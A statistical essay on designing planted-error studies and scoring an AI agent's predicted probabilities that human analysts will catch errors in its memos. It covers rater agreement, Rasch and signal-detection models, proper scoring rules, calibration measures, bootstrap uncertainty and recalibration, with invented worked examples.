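Kappa depends on how common catches are. Suppose the judges again agree on 80 comments, but these are five catches and 75 misses, and each judge accepts ten comments that the other rejects. Chance agreement is now about 75%, and kappa falls to 0.22. A tester should therefore report the whole two-by-two table. For more than two judges, or when some judges skip some comments, a tester can use Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance agreement.

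In the first table, the two judges produce similar overall catch rates, 52% and 48%. But the 12 comments that only judge A accepted might all concern one error, such as a missing caveat. If that error had 25 reviews and the judges agreed on the other 13, their catch rates for it would differ by 48 percentage points. The tester should check whether disagreements cluster on particular errors and clarify the rule for accepting comments before anyone compares the results with the model's predictions.

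Judges may also disagree with themselves. *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023) describes 19 people who rated some of the same conversations for safety in two phases, answering 25 questions about each. Eleven gave a different answer the second time in at least ten cases. Giving a judge some comments twice, without saying so, would reveal such inconsistency.

Low agreement between *reviewers* is not a reason to discard a study. If every reviewer has an independent 50% chance of catching each error, kappa between reviewers is zero, but the catch probability is still 0.5. Usability testers, who look for flaws in software and websites, have long known that two evaluators often report different problems. According to MeasuringU's *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?*, these differences generally remained even when evaluators watched the same videos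 of users.

### How many reviewers an error needs

*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) treats each person's label as the toss of a biased coin, with probability p of landing on "yes" and variance p(1 − p). If reviewers work independently, the same model gives the standard error of a catch rate, which is the typical distance between the observed rate and the true probability:

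$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At a true catch probability of 0.5, ten reviewers give a standard error of 0.16 and 40 give 0.08, so halving the standard error takes four times as many reviewers. If 30 out of 40 reviewers catch a mistake, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.60 to 0.86. That result is consistent with a model's prediction of either 0.65 or 0.8.

Disagreement is also easy to miss with only a few reviewers. In *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, raters split fairly evenly on about a quarter of the conversations, with 15 to 25 votes on each side. Much of this disagreement could have gone unnoticed with the usual three to five raters. If an error has a catch probability of 0.5, three reviewers will all catch it or all miss it a quarter of the time.

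With a budget of 1,000 reviews, a tester could give 25 errors 40 reviews each or 200 errors five each. More errors help estimate a model's average calibration, while more reviews per error help establish whether a particular prediction was right. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) simulated a similar choice for comparing two models with human ratings, and found that the better split depended on the measure. When the measure was the average size of each model's mistakes, more ratings per item helped more, and even 1,000 items needed at least 25 raters. When the measure was the number of items on which each model came closer, adding items helped more.

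These calculations become too optimistic if the same people review many memos. Forty analysts who each review ten flawed memos produce 400 reviews, but a careful analyst will tend to do well on all ten. If two reviews by the same analyst have a correlation of 0.1, the 400 reviews provide about as much information on the average catch rate as 210 independent ones. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found a similar problem in simulations. Accounting for each rater's behaviour across items raised the best number of raters for one dataset from 40 to 100.

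### Separating skill from difficulty

A low catch rate can mean that an error is hard or that the reviewers were weak. The Rasch model, which test designers developed to score exams, separates the two. As *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) explains, the probability of a correct response depends on the difference between a person's ability and an item's difficulty. For reviewers and errors, this gives

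$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \text{reviewer skill} - \text{error difficulty}$$

The left side is the logit, or log odds, of a catch. It is zero when P is 0.5 and rises as a catch becomes more likely.

| Error difficulty | Reviewer skill −1 | Reviewer skill 0 | Reviewer skill 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.50 |

A prediction of 0.73 for an error of difficulty 0 is right for reviewers of skill 1 but far too high for those of skill −1, so each prediction must be tied to a specified group of reviewers. The gap between beginners and advanced programmers in the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues shows that such differences can be large.

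The model is particularly useful when different people review different errors. Suppose reviewers of skill 1 catch a merge error half the time, and reviewers of skill −1 catch a typing error half the time. The catch rates are equal, but the merge error has a difficulty of 1 and the typing error −1. Reviewers of skill 0 would catch 27% of the merge errors and 73% of the typing errors. *Beyond Literacy* (2026), a study of how people read charts, uses the term separability to mean that the estimates of difficulty don't depend on which people took the test. Separability holds only if the model fits. The two groups must also have some errors or reviewers in common, because otherwise the tester can't tell whether one group is more skilled or had easier errors.

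To get back to a catch probability, the tester averages over the skills in the reviewer group. For an error of difficulty −1 and a group split equally among the table's three skill levels, the average is 0.70, compared with 0.73 for a reviewer at the middle level. This gap grows as the range of skills widens.

Schmettow and Vietze (2008) applied this family of models, item response theory, to usability inspection, where experts search a design for problems. Extensions can handle several complications in planted-error studies. The many-facet version adds terms for other influences, such as how severe the judge is. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes versions that let items differ in how sharply they separate strong from weak respondents, set a minimum success rate to account for guessing, and set a maximum below 100% because able people sometimes slip. The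 minimum matters if reviewers have to give a right-or-wrong verdict.

The model also assumes that a single scale of skill applies to every error. Whether Fukui's table fits this assumption depends on how strictly catches are counted. On Fukui's own count, the programmer did at least as well as both psychologists on every error. Under a strict rule, the programmer caught only the database flaw and the first psychologist caught only the tracking problem, so neither was the better reviewer overall. Three people are too few to establish a pattern, but specialists will often differ in this way. If accountants find wrong totals and engineers find lost records, the tester should estimate a separate skill for each type of error or treat the two professions as separate reviewer groups.

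### Errors that few reviewers saw

If only four people review an error and all of them catch it, its catch rate is 100%, but few testers would bet on the next reviewer catching it with certainty. Partial pooling moves such extreme results towards the average for all errors, and moves them further when there are fewer reviews. A simple version is

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{x_i + k\,\bar{p}}{n_i + k}$$

where x_i is the number of catches in n_i reviews of error i and p̄ is the average catch rate. The effect is the same as adding k imaginary reviews with an average result. If errors are similar in difficulty, k is large and the estimates move close together. If errors differ widely, k is small and each estimate stays near its own catch rate.

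With an average of 0.5 and k = 5, the estimate is 0.72 after four catches in four reviews and 0.94 after 40 catches in 40 reviews.

The results of Dissanayake and colleagues show how to choose k. The rates at which participants fixed the six silent defects ranged from 8% to 75%, but chance would have produced some of this spread even if the defects had been equally hard. Subtracting the expected chance variation leaves a standard deviation of about 0.19 between defects, which corresponds to a k of about 6. The estimate for the Billing defect then falls from 75% to 63%, and the one for Conflicts rises from 8% to 19%. These figures are rough because six defects are too few to estimate k precisely.

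A tester can do the same within the Rasch model by assuming that difficulties come from a common distribution. Pooling errors of the same type is often better, since a merge error seen by four people probably resembles other merge errors more than it resembles typing mistakes.

Partial pooling improves estimates of individual catch probabilities, but the tester should score a model's predictions against the individual reviews. Pooled estimates are closer to the average than the raw rates are, so scoring against them would make a model that predicted the average for every error look better than it should. The tester can use the pooled estimates to see which errors are hard to catch.

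### Shared blind spots

An average catch rate doesn't show how much a second reviewer would help. Suppose each reviewer catches half of all errors. If every error has a catch probability of 0.5 and reviewers work independently, two reviewers will together catch 75% on average. But if they all catch the same half, two reviewers still catch only 50%.

| Independent reviewers | Every error has a catch probability of 0.5 | Catch probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1 | Everyone catches half the errors, no one the rest |
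|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 67% | 50% |
| 5 | 97% | 83% | 50% |
| 20 | Over 99.9% | 95% | 50% |

For two reviewers, the share of errors that at least one of them catches is

$$1 - (1-\bar{p})^2 - \text{Var}(p_i)$$

so the variance in catch probabilities comes directly off the benefit of a second reviewer. In the earlier memo example, analysts catch mistyped totals, lost records and wrong years with probabilities of 0.95, 0.60 and 0.20, for an average of 0.70. Someone who used only the average would expect two analysts to miss 9% of errors. They would actually miss about 18%, and nearly three-quarters of those would be wrong years.

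Catch probabilities usually seem to vary from problem to problem. Schmettow devised a simple test for this in usability studies, which compares the observed results with those expected if every problem were equally easy to find. In most of the datasets examined, the problems were not equally easy to find, and ignoring this biased predictions of how many an evaluation would uncover. Evaluators find the easy problems repeatedly, which raises the average catch probability without revealing new problems.

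A model's prediction can be ambiguous in the same way. *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (2024) points out that a probability can express a model's uncertainty about being right or the share of people who would give an answer. If an agent says 0.5, it may expect half of reviewers to catch the error, or it may be unsure whether all of them or none of them will. Both beliefs justify 0.5 for a single reviewer, but the probability that at least one of two reviewers catches the error is 75% under the first and 50% under the second. The tester can tell them apart by also asking the agent for this two-reviewer probability.

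An error that every reviewer in a small study misses may not be a blind spot. If none of 12 reviewers catches it, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the catch probability is still 22%. If none of 40 catches it, the limit drops to about 7%.

Reviewers with similar backgrounds can also share a blind spot. Two analysts who learned the business from the same manager may both accept a sales definition that outsiders would question. The formula above assumes that the tester draws each reviewer independently from the whole group, so it overestimates what two colleagues from one team will catch. To find out how much, the tester has to compare pairs from the same team with pairs from different teams.

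### False alarms

A Rasch model fitted only to flawed memos will give a high skill score to someone who flags every memo. Signal detection theory also uses the results from clean memos, to separate the ability to recognise errors from the willingness to report them. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies this theory to people who monitor AI outputs for inaccuracy and unfairness.

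The theory assumes that each memo gives the reviewer some impression of how wrong it is. The reviewer reports an error if the impression is stronger than a personal threshold, the criterion. Flawed memos tend to give stronger impressions than clean ones, but the two overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions from flawed and clean memos, in standard deviations. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the formulas for sensitivity and for the criterion c:

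$$d' = z(H) - z(FA) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(z(H) + z(FA)\bigr)$$

H is the catch rate, FA is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. A positive c means the reviewer is reluctant to report errors.

Suppose analysts at two offices both catch 60% of errors. Office A raises false alarms on 20% of clean memos and office B on 5%.

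| | d′ | c | Catch rate at 20% false alarms | Catch rate at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 1.1 | 0.29 | 60% | 29% |
| Office B | 1.9 | 0.70 | 85% | 60% |

Office B's analysts are much better at recognising errors but report them more cautiously. A prediction of 0.6 is right for both offices today. If office B told its analysts to report weaker suspicions, its catch rate could rise to 85% without anyone becoming more skilled. The prediction would then be far too low for office B.

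*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives several cases where this distinction matters. Factory inspectors often detect fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because they become less willing to reject an item. Remedies that target this reluctance would fail if the inspectors were instead getting worse at recognising faults. Radiologists were once puzzled that they classified the same X-ray differently, until it emerged that some of them had different thresholds. They were then told to go through all images with a low threshold and re-examine the suspicious ones with a high one. Having memo reviewers work the same way would probably change the catch rate, so a tester should record any such instructions.

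Small studies give unstable values of d′, especially when there are no false alarms, because z of zero is minus infinity. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses a common correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of hits or false alarms and 1 to the number of trials. In the web-agent study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface, while false alarms on the 24 correct answers fell from two to none. With the correction, d′ rises from 1.4 to 2.2, an apparent large improvement that depends on just two verdicts.

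The formula for d′ also assumes that reviewers' impressions of flawed and clean memos both follow normal distributions with the same spread. Stanislaw and Todorov note that a tester can't check this from yes-or-no answers. If reviewers instead rate how likely each memo is to contain an error, the tester can check the assumption and also calculate the AUROC for telling flawed memos from clean ones.

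Neither measure shows whether a reviewer pointed to the planted error, because a reviewer can reject a flawed memo for the wrong reason. A study that requires reviewers to point to the error should report the catch rate for planted errors and the number of false complaints per clean memo, separately for each number of reviewers. The number of reviewers matters because two analysts who each raise false alarms on 20% of clean memos will together flag 36% if they work independently.

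## Scoring the model's predictions against the measured catches

Suppose the retailer's agent wrote five memos and a tester planted one error in each. The agent predicted how likely an analyst with 20 minutes was to catch each error. The same ten analysts then reviewed all five memos, with these invented results:

| Error | Prediction | Caught by | Catch rate | Squared gap | Disagreement | Brier score |
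|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 9 of 10 | 0.9 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.8 | 6 of 10 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| C | 0.7 | 2 of 10 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.6 | 4 of 10 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| E | 0.5 | 4 of 10 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| **Average** | **0.70** | | **0.50** | **0.068** | **0.194** | **0.262** |

The agent expected 70% of the reviews to catch the error, and 50% did. The last three columns show how much that cost it.

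### Why honest probabilities score best

The Brier score for error B is the average squared difference between the prediction and each outcome. Each of the six catches scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each of the four misses scores 0.8² = 0.64, so the average is 0.28. Over all 50 reviews the agent scores 0.262, and lower is better. Some papers add up the squared differences for both outcomes, caught and missed, which doubles every figure. *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (Mimori, Sasada and colleagues, 2020) notes that Brier's original version did this, so a tester should check which version a published score uses.

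If the true catch probability is q and the model predicts p, its expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The model's prediction doesn't affect the second term, and the first is zero only when p equals q. If a model estimates that 60% of analysts will catch an error, its expected score under that estimate is 0.24 for a prediction of 0.6, 0.28 for 0.8 and 0.40 for 1. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule strictly proper if stating one's true belief is the only way to get the best expected score.

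Some sensible-looking rules fail this test. If the tester used the absolute difference between prediction and outcome instead of the squared difference, the same model's expected penalty would be 0.48 for predicting 0.6 and 0.40 for predicting 1, so training on that rule would teach a model to exaggerate.

The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. It is −ln p if the reviewer catches the error and −ln(1 − p) if the reviewer misses it. (Gneiting and Raftery reverse the sign so that higher is better, but *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that most recent work treats lower as better.) It differs from the Brier score mainly in how it treats near-certain predictions. If the reviewer misses the error, the Brier score is 0.98 for a prediction of 0.99 and 1 for a prediction of 1. The logarithmic scores are 4.6 and infinity, so one careless prediction of certainty can outweigh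 hundreds of good predictions. A tester who uses the logarithmic score should cap the predictions beforehand, at 0.99 for example.

In the example, the agent did slightly worse under both rules than it would have by always predicting the base rate, the overall share of reviews that caught the error. Its logarithmic score is 0.717 and its Brier score is 0.262, while predicting 0.5 every time would give 0.693 and 0.250.

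### How much of the score is disagreement

The equation above also works with the observed catch rates. Of the agent's score of 0.262, 0.068 is the squared gap between its predictions and the catch rates, and 0.194 is disagreement among the analysts, called the disagreement floor. A predictor that knew every catch rate in advance would still have scored 0.194, because a single prediction for error B, for example, can't match both the six analysts who caught it and the four who missed it.

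Most of the agent's gap comes from predictions that were too high. Subtracting 0.2 from each one lowers its score to 0.222, well below the 0.250 from always predicting the base rate of 0.5. This correction would not have brought the score below 0.250 if the predictions had contained no information about which errors were easier to catch, so the ranking was somewhat useful, although error C was badly out of place.

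These figures treat the catch rates as exact, which ten reviewers can't provide. Even a perfect prediction would usually differ somewhat from the rate that ten analysts happen to produce, so the measured gap is too large and the floor too small. Mimori and colleagues derive a correction for exactly this situation, in which several people judge each item. With r as the catch rate and n as the number of reviewers, the corrected gap for one error is

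$$(p - r)^2 - \frac{r(1-r)}{n-1}$$

Averaged over the five errors, the correction moves 0.194/9, or about 0.022, from the gap to the floor. The floor becomes 0.216 and the gap 0.046, while the total stays at 0.262. Subtracting 0.2 from the predictions reduces the corrected gap to 0.006.

The correction needs at least two reviewers per error and matters most when there are few reviewers. But Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, found that similar corrections to the parts of the Brier score made the estimates more variable. A corrected gap can even be negative, as it would be if the predictions matched all five catch rates. The tester should report the negative number as it is, because rounding it up to zero would put back some of the bias.

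Majority verdicts distort the Brier score as well as calibration error. In the example, the verdicts are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0.

| Predictions for A to E | Score on all 50 reviews | Score on majority verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's | 0.262 | 0.230 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| The agent's, minus 0.2 | 0.222 | 0.150 |
| The exact catch rates | 0.194 | 0.106 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.300 | 0.000 |

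On majority verdicts, the person who knew every catch rate scores 0.106, a worse score than that of someone who predicts only 1 or 0. But the person who predicts only 1 or 0 has the worst score in the table on the individual reviews.

### Calibration and discrimination

A single score can hide whether predictions are poorly calibrated or poorly ranked. Always predicting 0.5 gives perfect calibration in the example but doesn't rank the errors at all. A model can also rank the errors perfectly while stating probabilities that are all far too high.

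The simplest measure of calibration is the average prediction minus the average catch rate, here +0.20. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well language models judge their own answers, reports this signed gap alongside the Brier score because the gap shows whether predictions are too high or too low. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (Hebling Vieira, 2026) splits the Brier score into three terms, one of which is the square of the signed gap. For the agent this term is 0.04, which is exactly how much its score improved when it subtracted 0.2 from every prediction. The other two terms measure how well the predictions vary with the outcomes. All three would be zero only if the agent foresaw each analyst's result, so where reviewers disagree, the realistic target is the disagreement floor.

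A reliability diagram shows calibration in more detail. The tester groups similar predictions and plots each group's average prediction against its catch rate. Points near the diagonal indicate good calibration, and points below it indicate overclaiming. In the example, A lies on the diagonal and the other four errors lie below it, with C the furthest away.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance of these points from the diagonal, weighted by the number of predictions in each group. One weakness is that ECE depends on the grouping. After 0.2 is subtracted from the agent's predictions, ECE is 0.12 if each prediction forms its own group, 0.08 if the tester puts A and B in one group and the rest in another, and zero if all the predictions are in one group. It is zero in the last case because overclaiming on C and underclaiming on A cancel out, and the average prediction equals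 the average catch rate.

ECE is also too high in small samples, because chance pushes points off the diagonal and the absolute value counts every deviation as error. If the true catch probabilities were 0.9, 0.6, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 and a model predicted them exactly, ten reviews per error would still give an average ECE of about 0.11, so the 0.12 in the example is no evidence of a remaining fault. When Mimori and colleagues simulated a perfect predictor, their corrected estimates came much closer to the true error of zero than the uncorrected ones, even with two labels per item. *T-Cal* (2022), a statistical test for calibration, likewise uses a corrected estimate based on squared distances.

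The tester can measure discrimination with the AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen catch had a higher prediction than a randomly chosen miss, with ties counting half. The agent's AUROC is 0.69. Subtracting 0.2 from every prediction leaves it unchanged, because the predictions stay in the same order. Even the exact catch rates would score only 0.76, because four analysts missed error B and two caught error C. The tester should report this ceiling next to the agent's AUROC, since 0.69 looks mediocre without it.

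The Brier score also equals reliability (the squared gap) minus resolution (how much catch rates differ between groups of predictions) plus uncertainty (the score of the base rate). *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives this split. For the agent, it gives 0.068 − 0.056 + 0.250. Resolution, often taken as a measure of discrimination, does not measure it here because every prediction in the example is different. Each error therefore forms its own group, and the agent would get the same 0.056 if it had ranked the errors in reverse.

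*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for programs that predict whether a language model will answer a question correctly, uses a more practical measure. It drops the questions with the lowest predicted chance of success and plots the model's accuracy on the rest. To apply this to human reviewers, the tester would start with the error predicted most likely to be caught and add the others in descending order. The catch rate is 90% for A alone, 75% for A and B, 57% for the first three errors, and 50% for all five. An office that will tolerate one analyst missing up to 20% of such errors could rely on a single review only for A.

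Pacchiardi and colleagues combine prediction with performance because a language model that always fails is perfectly predictable. The same problem arises here. If nobody ever catches an error, a model that predicts a zero probability of being caught for every error gets a perfect Brier score. The score measures how good the predictions are, so the tester has to report the catch rates separately to show whether anyone is catching errors.

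### How certain the result is

The agent scored 0.012 worse than the base rate, but that result could easily change with other errors. To estimate how easily, the tester can use the bootstrap, which means drawing five errors at random from the five in the study, with repeats allowed, recalculating the difference, and repeating this thousands of times. In the example, the agent beats a constant 0.5 in 36% of these draws. The advantage it gains from subtracting 0.2 could also easily change, since 86% of it comes from error A.

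Those draws change only the errors, but the tester also wants to know about other analysts. Because the same ten analysts reviewed every memo, each draw should also pick ten analysts, allowing repeats, and use those ten for every error. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* reports simulations with safety ratings of chatbot conversations. A comparison of two models gave a p-value of 0.019 when the simulation picked new raters for each conversation, and 0.045 when it kept the same raters across conversations. Picking new raters made the same data look like stronger evidence. If separate groups of analysts review separate batches of memos, the tester should draw whole batches first, then errors and analysts within them. For one comparison of models on comment ratings, drawing by batches raised the number of ratings needed for a significant result from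 500 to 2,500.

The number of errors a study needs depends on the difference it is trying to detect. If the variation among the five errors is typical, a study would need about 700 errors to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.012, like the one between the agent and the base rate. The difference of 0.028 between the corrected agent and the base rate is larger and varies less from error to error, so about 27 errors would give the same chance of detecting it. Both figures are rough because five errors are too few to estimate the variation well.

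Estimating ECE takes far more data, according to Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*. Wang argues that with m labelled answers, no method can reliably estimate a model's ECE more closely than about

$$\left(\frac{L\,\varepsilon}{m}\right)^{1/3}$$

where ε is the share of answers the model gets wrong and L limits how quickly the calibration gap changes with the stated confidence. With L = 1, moving from a prediction of 0.7 to 0.8 can change the gap by at most 0.1. Because of the cube root, halving the uncertainty takes eight times as much data, compared with four times for an ordinary average.

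For catch predictions, ε is the share of reviews that miss the error, which is 0.5 in the example. With L = 1 and 50 reviews, the formula gives 0.22, slightly more than the agent's measured ECE of 0.20. Reducing that to 0.05 would take 4,000 reviews. These numbers are rough because the theorem gives the rate at which the uncertainty shrinks but omits a constant multiplier. The theorem also assumes that answers are independent, but ten reviews of the same error share one prediction and one difficulty. A study with 4,000 reviews of 100 errors therefore provides much less information about calibration than the formula suggests.

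There are other reasons to be cautious about Wang's paper. It is a single-author preprint, and its proof leaves a small (logarithmic) gap between what is possible and what it shows to be impossible. It also assumes that many of the model's stated confidences lie close to its accuracy, whereas catch predictions may be spread more widely. Some of its claims about benchmarks compare differences in accuracy with the limit for calibration, although Wang puts the calibration limit on one large benchmark at 4.7 times the accuracy limit. The paper also gives two figures, 80% and 89%, for how often models' confidence failed to predict their calibration gap, based on different sets of comparisons.

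Independent work supports the general point. Wang credits two earlier groups with showing that the cube-root rate is achievable. *T-Cal* tests only whether a model is miscalibrated at all, which is easier, and its formula implies that halving the smallest detectable fault takes about 5.7 times as much data when there are two outcomes and the gap changes similarly smoothly. Wang's emphasis on rare errors is less relevant to human review because it concerns models that are almost always right, whereas people missed a large share of the errors in most of the studies of human checking.

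Wang also finds that choosing which confidence levels to test reduces the uncertainty to a square-root rate. A tester with a limited budget could apply this by concentrating reviews on errors whose predictions are near the level at which the office would change its decision.

### When overclaiming does more harm

The Brier score penalises a prediction that is 0.3 too high as much as one that is 0.3 too low. But an office that overestimates an analyst's chance of catching an error may let the error through, while one that underestimates it only wastes time on an extra check.

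Suppose each of the five memos has a 10% chance of containing its error, a missed error wastes 600 minutes, and a thorough second check takes 20 minutes and always finds the error. Relying on one analyst then loses an average of 60 × (1 − p) minutes per memo, where p is the chance that the analyst catches the error, so skipping the second check makes sense only if p is above two-thirds. Overclaiming can waste an average of up to 40 minutes per memo, and underclaiming up to 20.

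A manager who follows the agent's predictions skips the second check for A, B and C. This takes an average of 23.6 minutes per memo, compared with 20 minutes for ignoring the agent and checking everything. Subtracting 0.2 from the predictions leaves only A above two-thirds and reduces the average to 17.2 minutes, the lowest possible with these catch rates. The error in C's prediction accounted for most of the extra time, because 0.7 was just high enough for the manager to skip the second check.

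Doubling the penalty for misses to reflect this asymmetry would make the score no longer proper. A model that believes the catch probability is 0.6 would get its best expected score by reporting 0.43, so the manager would receive numbers that aren't the model's actual estimates.

Gneiting and Raftery describe how to weight costs and keep the score proper. Every proper score for a yes-or-no event is equivalent to averaging the cost of bad decisions over many possible thresholds like the two-thirds above. The Brier score gives all thresholds equal weight. If the tester gives them weight in proportion to their height, so that decisions requiring a high catch probability count most, the formula leads to these penalties:

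$$\text{caught: } 1 - 3p^2 + 2p^3 \qquad\qquad \text{missed: } 2p^3$$

Predicting 1 before a miss now gets a penalty of 2, while predicting 0 before a catch gets a penalty of 1. The best prediction is still the true probability. The agent's predictions now score 0.397, a constant prediction of 0.5 scores 0.375, and the agent's predictions lowered by 0.2 score 0.326. The tester should choose the weights before seeing the results and also report the ordinary Brier score so that others can compare.

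### Scoring an uninformed prediction

So far the agent has given a separate prediction for each known error. An uninformed prediction is one number for a whole memo. To score it, the tester makes several copies of the memo, plants a different error in each, and compares the prediction with the average catch rate.

Suppose the same five errors are alternatives in a single memo, with a different ten analysts reviewing each copy. If the agent predicts 0.7 for the memo, its squared gap is (0.7 − 0.5)² = 0.04, and its Brier score over the 50 reviews is 0.29. The best possible score with a single number is 0.25, which is still higher than the 0.194 for separate predictions because one number has to cover errors with different catch rates, such as A and C. Mimori and colleagues call this difference, here 0.056, the grouping loss. An uninformed prediction will therefore usually have a worse Brier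 score than an informed one, even if the model knows just as much about reviewers.

The average also has to reflect how often the model makes each error. If 40% of its real errors resemble A, 30% resemble B and 10% resemble each of the others, the right target is

$$0.4(0.9) + 0.3(0.6) + 0.1(0.2 + 0.4 + 0.4) = 0.64$$

and the agent's 0.7 is nearly right. With these weights, its score is 0.234, close to the best possible 0.230. The tester should fix the weights in advance, because choosing them afterwards can make almost any prediction look good.

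Five errors are a small sample of what could go wrong in a memo. With equal weights, the standard error of the average catch rate is about 0.12, so a gap of 0.2 could partly be due to chance in which errors were chosen. The tester also needs many memos to find out whether the agent can predict which ones are easier to check. In the bootstrap, the tester should resample whole memos, keeping each memo's errors together.

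### Baselines to beat

Brier scores from different studies are hard to compare because they depend on how often reviews catch the error. If 90% of reviews catch it, always predicting 0.9 scores 0.09, so a model that scores 0.12 is worse than a constant guess. If half catch it, always predicting 0.5 scores 0.25, so 0.22 may be a good result. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore also use Robert Winkler's version of the score, in which 0 means no better than predicting the average and 1 means perfect. A simpler version divides the improvement over always predicting the base rate by the largest possible improvement. Gneiting and Raftery warn that such skill scores are generally not proper, although for the Brier score the benefit of gaming them disappears as the number of predictions grows. Skill scores are fine for reporting results, but training should use the plain Brier score.

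The overall catch rate is the easiest baseline to beat. The catch rate for each type of error is a harder one. Suppose A and B are copying mistakes, which analysts catch 75% of the time, while C, D and E are mistakes in the analysis, which they catch 33% of the time. Predicting these two rates gives a Brier score of 0.208, which is better than the agent's score even after subtracting 0.2 from its predictions. A model that can't beat this baseline may correctly rate copying mistakes as easy to see, but it hasn't been shown to assess individual errors beyond their type, and an office could get the same benefit from a short list of typical catch rates.

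The most informative comparison is with human experts who predict the catch rates themselves. They should see the same memo and descriptions of the error and reviewers as the model, and they should not have reviewed the memo in the study. Comparing the model with a typical expert can give a very different result from comparing it with the average of several, because averaging removes individual mistakes. ffrench-Constant and colleagues had a single volunteer, who received a Brier score of 0.105 on confidence in answers, within the top three of 15 models. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) compared models with a crowd's average forecast of future events. The crowd scored 0.061, while the best version of the models tested scored 0.125. Both comparisons involve other kinds of prediction, so neither shows how well experts predict what their colleagues will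 catch.

The model may also give no number for some errors. Leaving these errors out would reward it for avoiding hard cases. ffrench-Constant and colleagues assign refusals and unreadable answers the confidence of a random guess. A tester can similarly replace each missing prediction with the overall catch rate from earlier errors.

### Recalibration and held-out errors

Subtracting 0.2 was a simple form of recalibration, which adjusts a model's stated probabilities in light of past results. But it would turn a prediction of 0.1 into −0.1, which isn't a valid probability. Platt scaling avoids this by passing the prediction through an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers. Isotonic regression fits a step function whose only restriction is that a higher original prediction never gets a lower adjusted one. Neither method can correct the order of the agent's predictions, so C will never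 fall below D and E.

The danger is that recalibration fits the accidents of the errors it learned from. To measure this, the tester can leave out one error at a time, fit the adjustment to the other four and score it on the one left out. (For isotonic regression, the scores below draw straight lines between the steps.)

| Predictions | Fitted and scored on all five errors | Scored on errors left out of the fit |
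|---|---|---|
| The agent's, unadjusted | 0.262 | 0.262 |
| Overall catch rate | 0.250 | 0.282 |
| Catch rate for the error type | 0.208 | 0.242 |
| The agent's, minus its average overclaim | 0.222 | 0.238 |
| The agent's, after isotonic regression | 0.199 | 0.234 |

In the first column, isotonic regression scores 0.199, below the corrected disagreement floor of 0.216. No predictor can be expected to score that low with new reviewers, so part of the result is chance. On errors left out of the fit, isotonic regression barely beats simple subtraction. The unadjusted agent now does better than the overall catch rate, because the 0.5 in the earlier comparison was calculated from the same reviews it was used to predict. The resulting penalty to the catch rate's score is unusually large because there are only five errors, and it would be tiny with 100.

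The tester has to keep every review of a test error out of the fit. If five reviews of error C go into the fit and the other five into the test, the fitted adjustment will already reflect how hard C is to catch, so the test will overstate how well it predicts catches of new errors. If a test error comes from a memo with other errors, those should stay out of the fit too. To claim that the adjustment works for a different team of analysts, the tester also needs test reviews from people who took no part in the fit.

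Dai and colleagues developed a more elaborate method, the Beta-Bernoulli calibrator. A small language model reads a forecasting question and another model's initial forecast, then produces a mixture of Beta distributions over plausible probabilities. The mean of this distribution becomes the new forecast, and its width shows how uncertain that forecast is. They trained the calibrator on question outcomes and human forecasts, then tested it on later questions. With initial forecasts from Claude Sonnet 4, the Brier score improved from 0.146 to 0.125, compared with 0.129 for both Platt scaling and isotonic regression. Because the calibrator reads the question, it can also change how the forecasts are ranked, and the AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.74.

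Catch probabilities would suit this method well. An election or a product launch happens only once, so outcomes alone can't distinguish a narrow range of probabilities around 0.6 from a wide one. That is why Dai and colleagues also needed human forecasts. A planted error gets many reviews, which show how much the catch probability varies between errors that look alike. The width of the range matters if an office has two independent reviewers. Together they catch about 84% of errors if the range around 0.6 is as narrow as a Beta(30, 20) distribution, and 80% if it is as wide as Beta(3, 2).

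Dai and colleagues also took adjustments learned on two forecasting platforms and applied them to questions from a third, Kalshi. For the model Qwen3-32B, the standard corrections made calibration worse. Platt scaling raised the ECE from 0.097 to 0.148, and isotonic regression raised it to 0.141. Their own calibrator lowered it to 0.059. An adjustment learned on copying mistakes in sales memos could fail in the same way on errors in code, or after the office halves the reviewing time. Before using it in either case, a tester should collect some new errors and reviews and compare the adjusted predictions with the original ones.

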